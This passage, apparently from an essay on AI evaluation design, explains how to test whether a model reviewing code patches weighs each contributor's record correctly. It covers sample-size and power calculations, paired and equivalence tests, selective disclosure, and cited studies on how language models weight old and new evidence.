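A source gap of 2 points is hard to detect. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 97% and 95%. The number of trials needed for each contributor is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.97 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,500

Pairing can reduce this. If the model sees the same patch once under each contributor's record, only the patches on which its decision changes help to measure the gap. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives the smallest detectable difference as:

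2.8 × √(share of items on which the decision changes ÷ number of items)

If the model accepts 3% of patches only when they come from the good contributor and 1% only when they come from the poor one, its decision changes on 4% of patches. The experiment then needs about 780 patches, each tested twice, or 1,560 trials instead of the 3,000 needed without pairing. If the model's two decisions about a patch were unrelated, they would differ on 7.7% of patches, and pairing would not reduce the number of trials.

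Test questions that reword the same patch are related, so they provide less information than the same number of independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for related questions. With six wordings of each item and a correlation of 0.5 between the answers, 1,500 trials provide about as much information as 430 independent ones.

Failing to find a gap doesn't show that there isn't one, because a small or noisy experiment can miss a difference that matters. In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) call assuming otherwise one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) shows how easily this mistake can happen. People judging comments without a source label were slightly less confident about those with faulty reasoning than about the others (3.82 against 3.93). When the comments had labels, the difference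 wasn't significant, which the study takes as a hint that labels inflate confidence. But the direct test of whether labels changed the difference wasn't significant either.

Showing that a check has removed the source gap requires an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin in advance, say 2 points, and tests whether the data rule out gaps above +2 and below −2. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None was based on a margin set in advance.

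If the decision changes on 4% of patches and the true gap is zero, Singh's formula for the number of items gives about 620 patches. That is too few for the 80% chance of success he intends, because both halves of the test have to succeed, and with 620 patches that happens only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance requires about 860 patches.

A gap can be statistically detectable and still too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), four models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles differed detectably, but by at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin. A tester could always pass a model by choosing a generous margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids that choice by reporting the tightest margin the data support. If a tester compared 1,500 paired patches and found a gap of 2 points, with decisions changing on 4% of patches, they could report that the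 gap is probably no larger than 2.9 points.

### When some source gap is correct

Another condition tests whether the model still allows for the possibility that evidence was selected. The contributor shows real passing results for 12 tests, and the tool can rerun only those 12. The project has many other tests, and one patch in five fails at least one of them. Both contributors' past patches worked equally often, but when a patch broke something, the more candid contributor reported it nine times in ten and the other only one time in ten.

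The model then answers two questions. The first is whether the 12 tests pass, which the model can check, so the source gap should be close to zero. The second is whether the whole project still works, and the answer depends partly on what the contributor would have mentioned. The numbers are the same as in the used car example, so the correct answers are about 98% for the candid contributor and 82% for the other, a source gap of 16 points.

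A model that is equally confident in both contributors' patches on the second question has been naive. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) defines a naive belief as what a receiver would conclude if she assumed that the sender had disclosed every result, and that assumption would lead to equal confidence here. People often make part of this mistake, according to experiments cited in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026).

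A model could also produce the right gap for the wrong reason, by preferring the candid contributor. To detect this, the tester can add a version in which neither contributor could run the remaining tests. Their silence about those tests is then uninformative, so the correct answer is 80% for both. A model that still shows a 16-point gap is relying on the label.

### How firmly the model holds its answer

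Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and their acceptance rates won't show the difference. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a model believes from how much evidence it treats as supporting that belief. If one person has seen an unfamiliar coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40, both should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. If it lands heads, the first person should raise their estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

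Li and colleagues gave models some evidence about a coin, followed it with new tosses and measured how far the old evidence still affected the answer. They express this as a weight:

weight = number of new tosses × (influence of the old evidence ÷ influence of the new tosses)

An ideal reasoner gives 64 old tosses a weight of 64, whether it sees the full sequence or just the totals. Nine open-weight models gave them a weight of 20 to 53 as a sequence and 9 to 151 as totals, and the largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. Among the commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight it gave the sequence.

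The researchers also had a source state the coin's chance of heads, and described its past reports as accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A good reasoner would discount the less accurate source from the start and abandon its figure once the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3-32B did both on the main version of the question. Even its discount was small: on a scale where 1 is complete agreement with the source, its first answers scored 0.99 for the 95% source and 0.82 for the 55% source.

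The patch experiment needs a different follow-up, because a patch either works or doesn't. If a model gives two patches a 97% chance of working, the same new, independent evidence should change either estimate equally, however the model reached it. News about the source should affect the estimates differently. Suppose a model gives 97% to one patch because its contributor is almost always right, and 97% to another, from an unknown contributor, because it passed a partial check. The model is then told that strangers had taken over both accounts before the patches arrived. If patches start at even odds and the strangers couldn't have shaped their patch to fool the check, the trusted contributor's patch should fall to 50% and the checked one should stay at 97%. A model that lowers both equally, or neither, has not kept track of what each estimate was based on.

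Li and colleagues argue that the open-weight models keep no running count of their evidence and instead estimate its weight each time from the text in their context. An assistant that shortens a long conversation to "patch accepted, 97% likely to work" might therefore be unable to respond correctly to the news about the accounts. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, the 64 tosses had a weight of 58 to 67 in either form. To see whether writing out the evidence also works for patches, the tester can run the follow-up twice, once with a summary that gives only the verdict and once with one that also records which tests the assistant ran.
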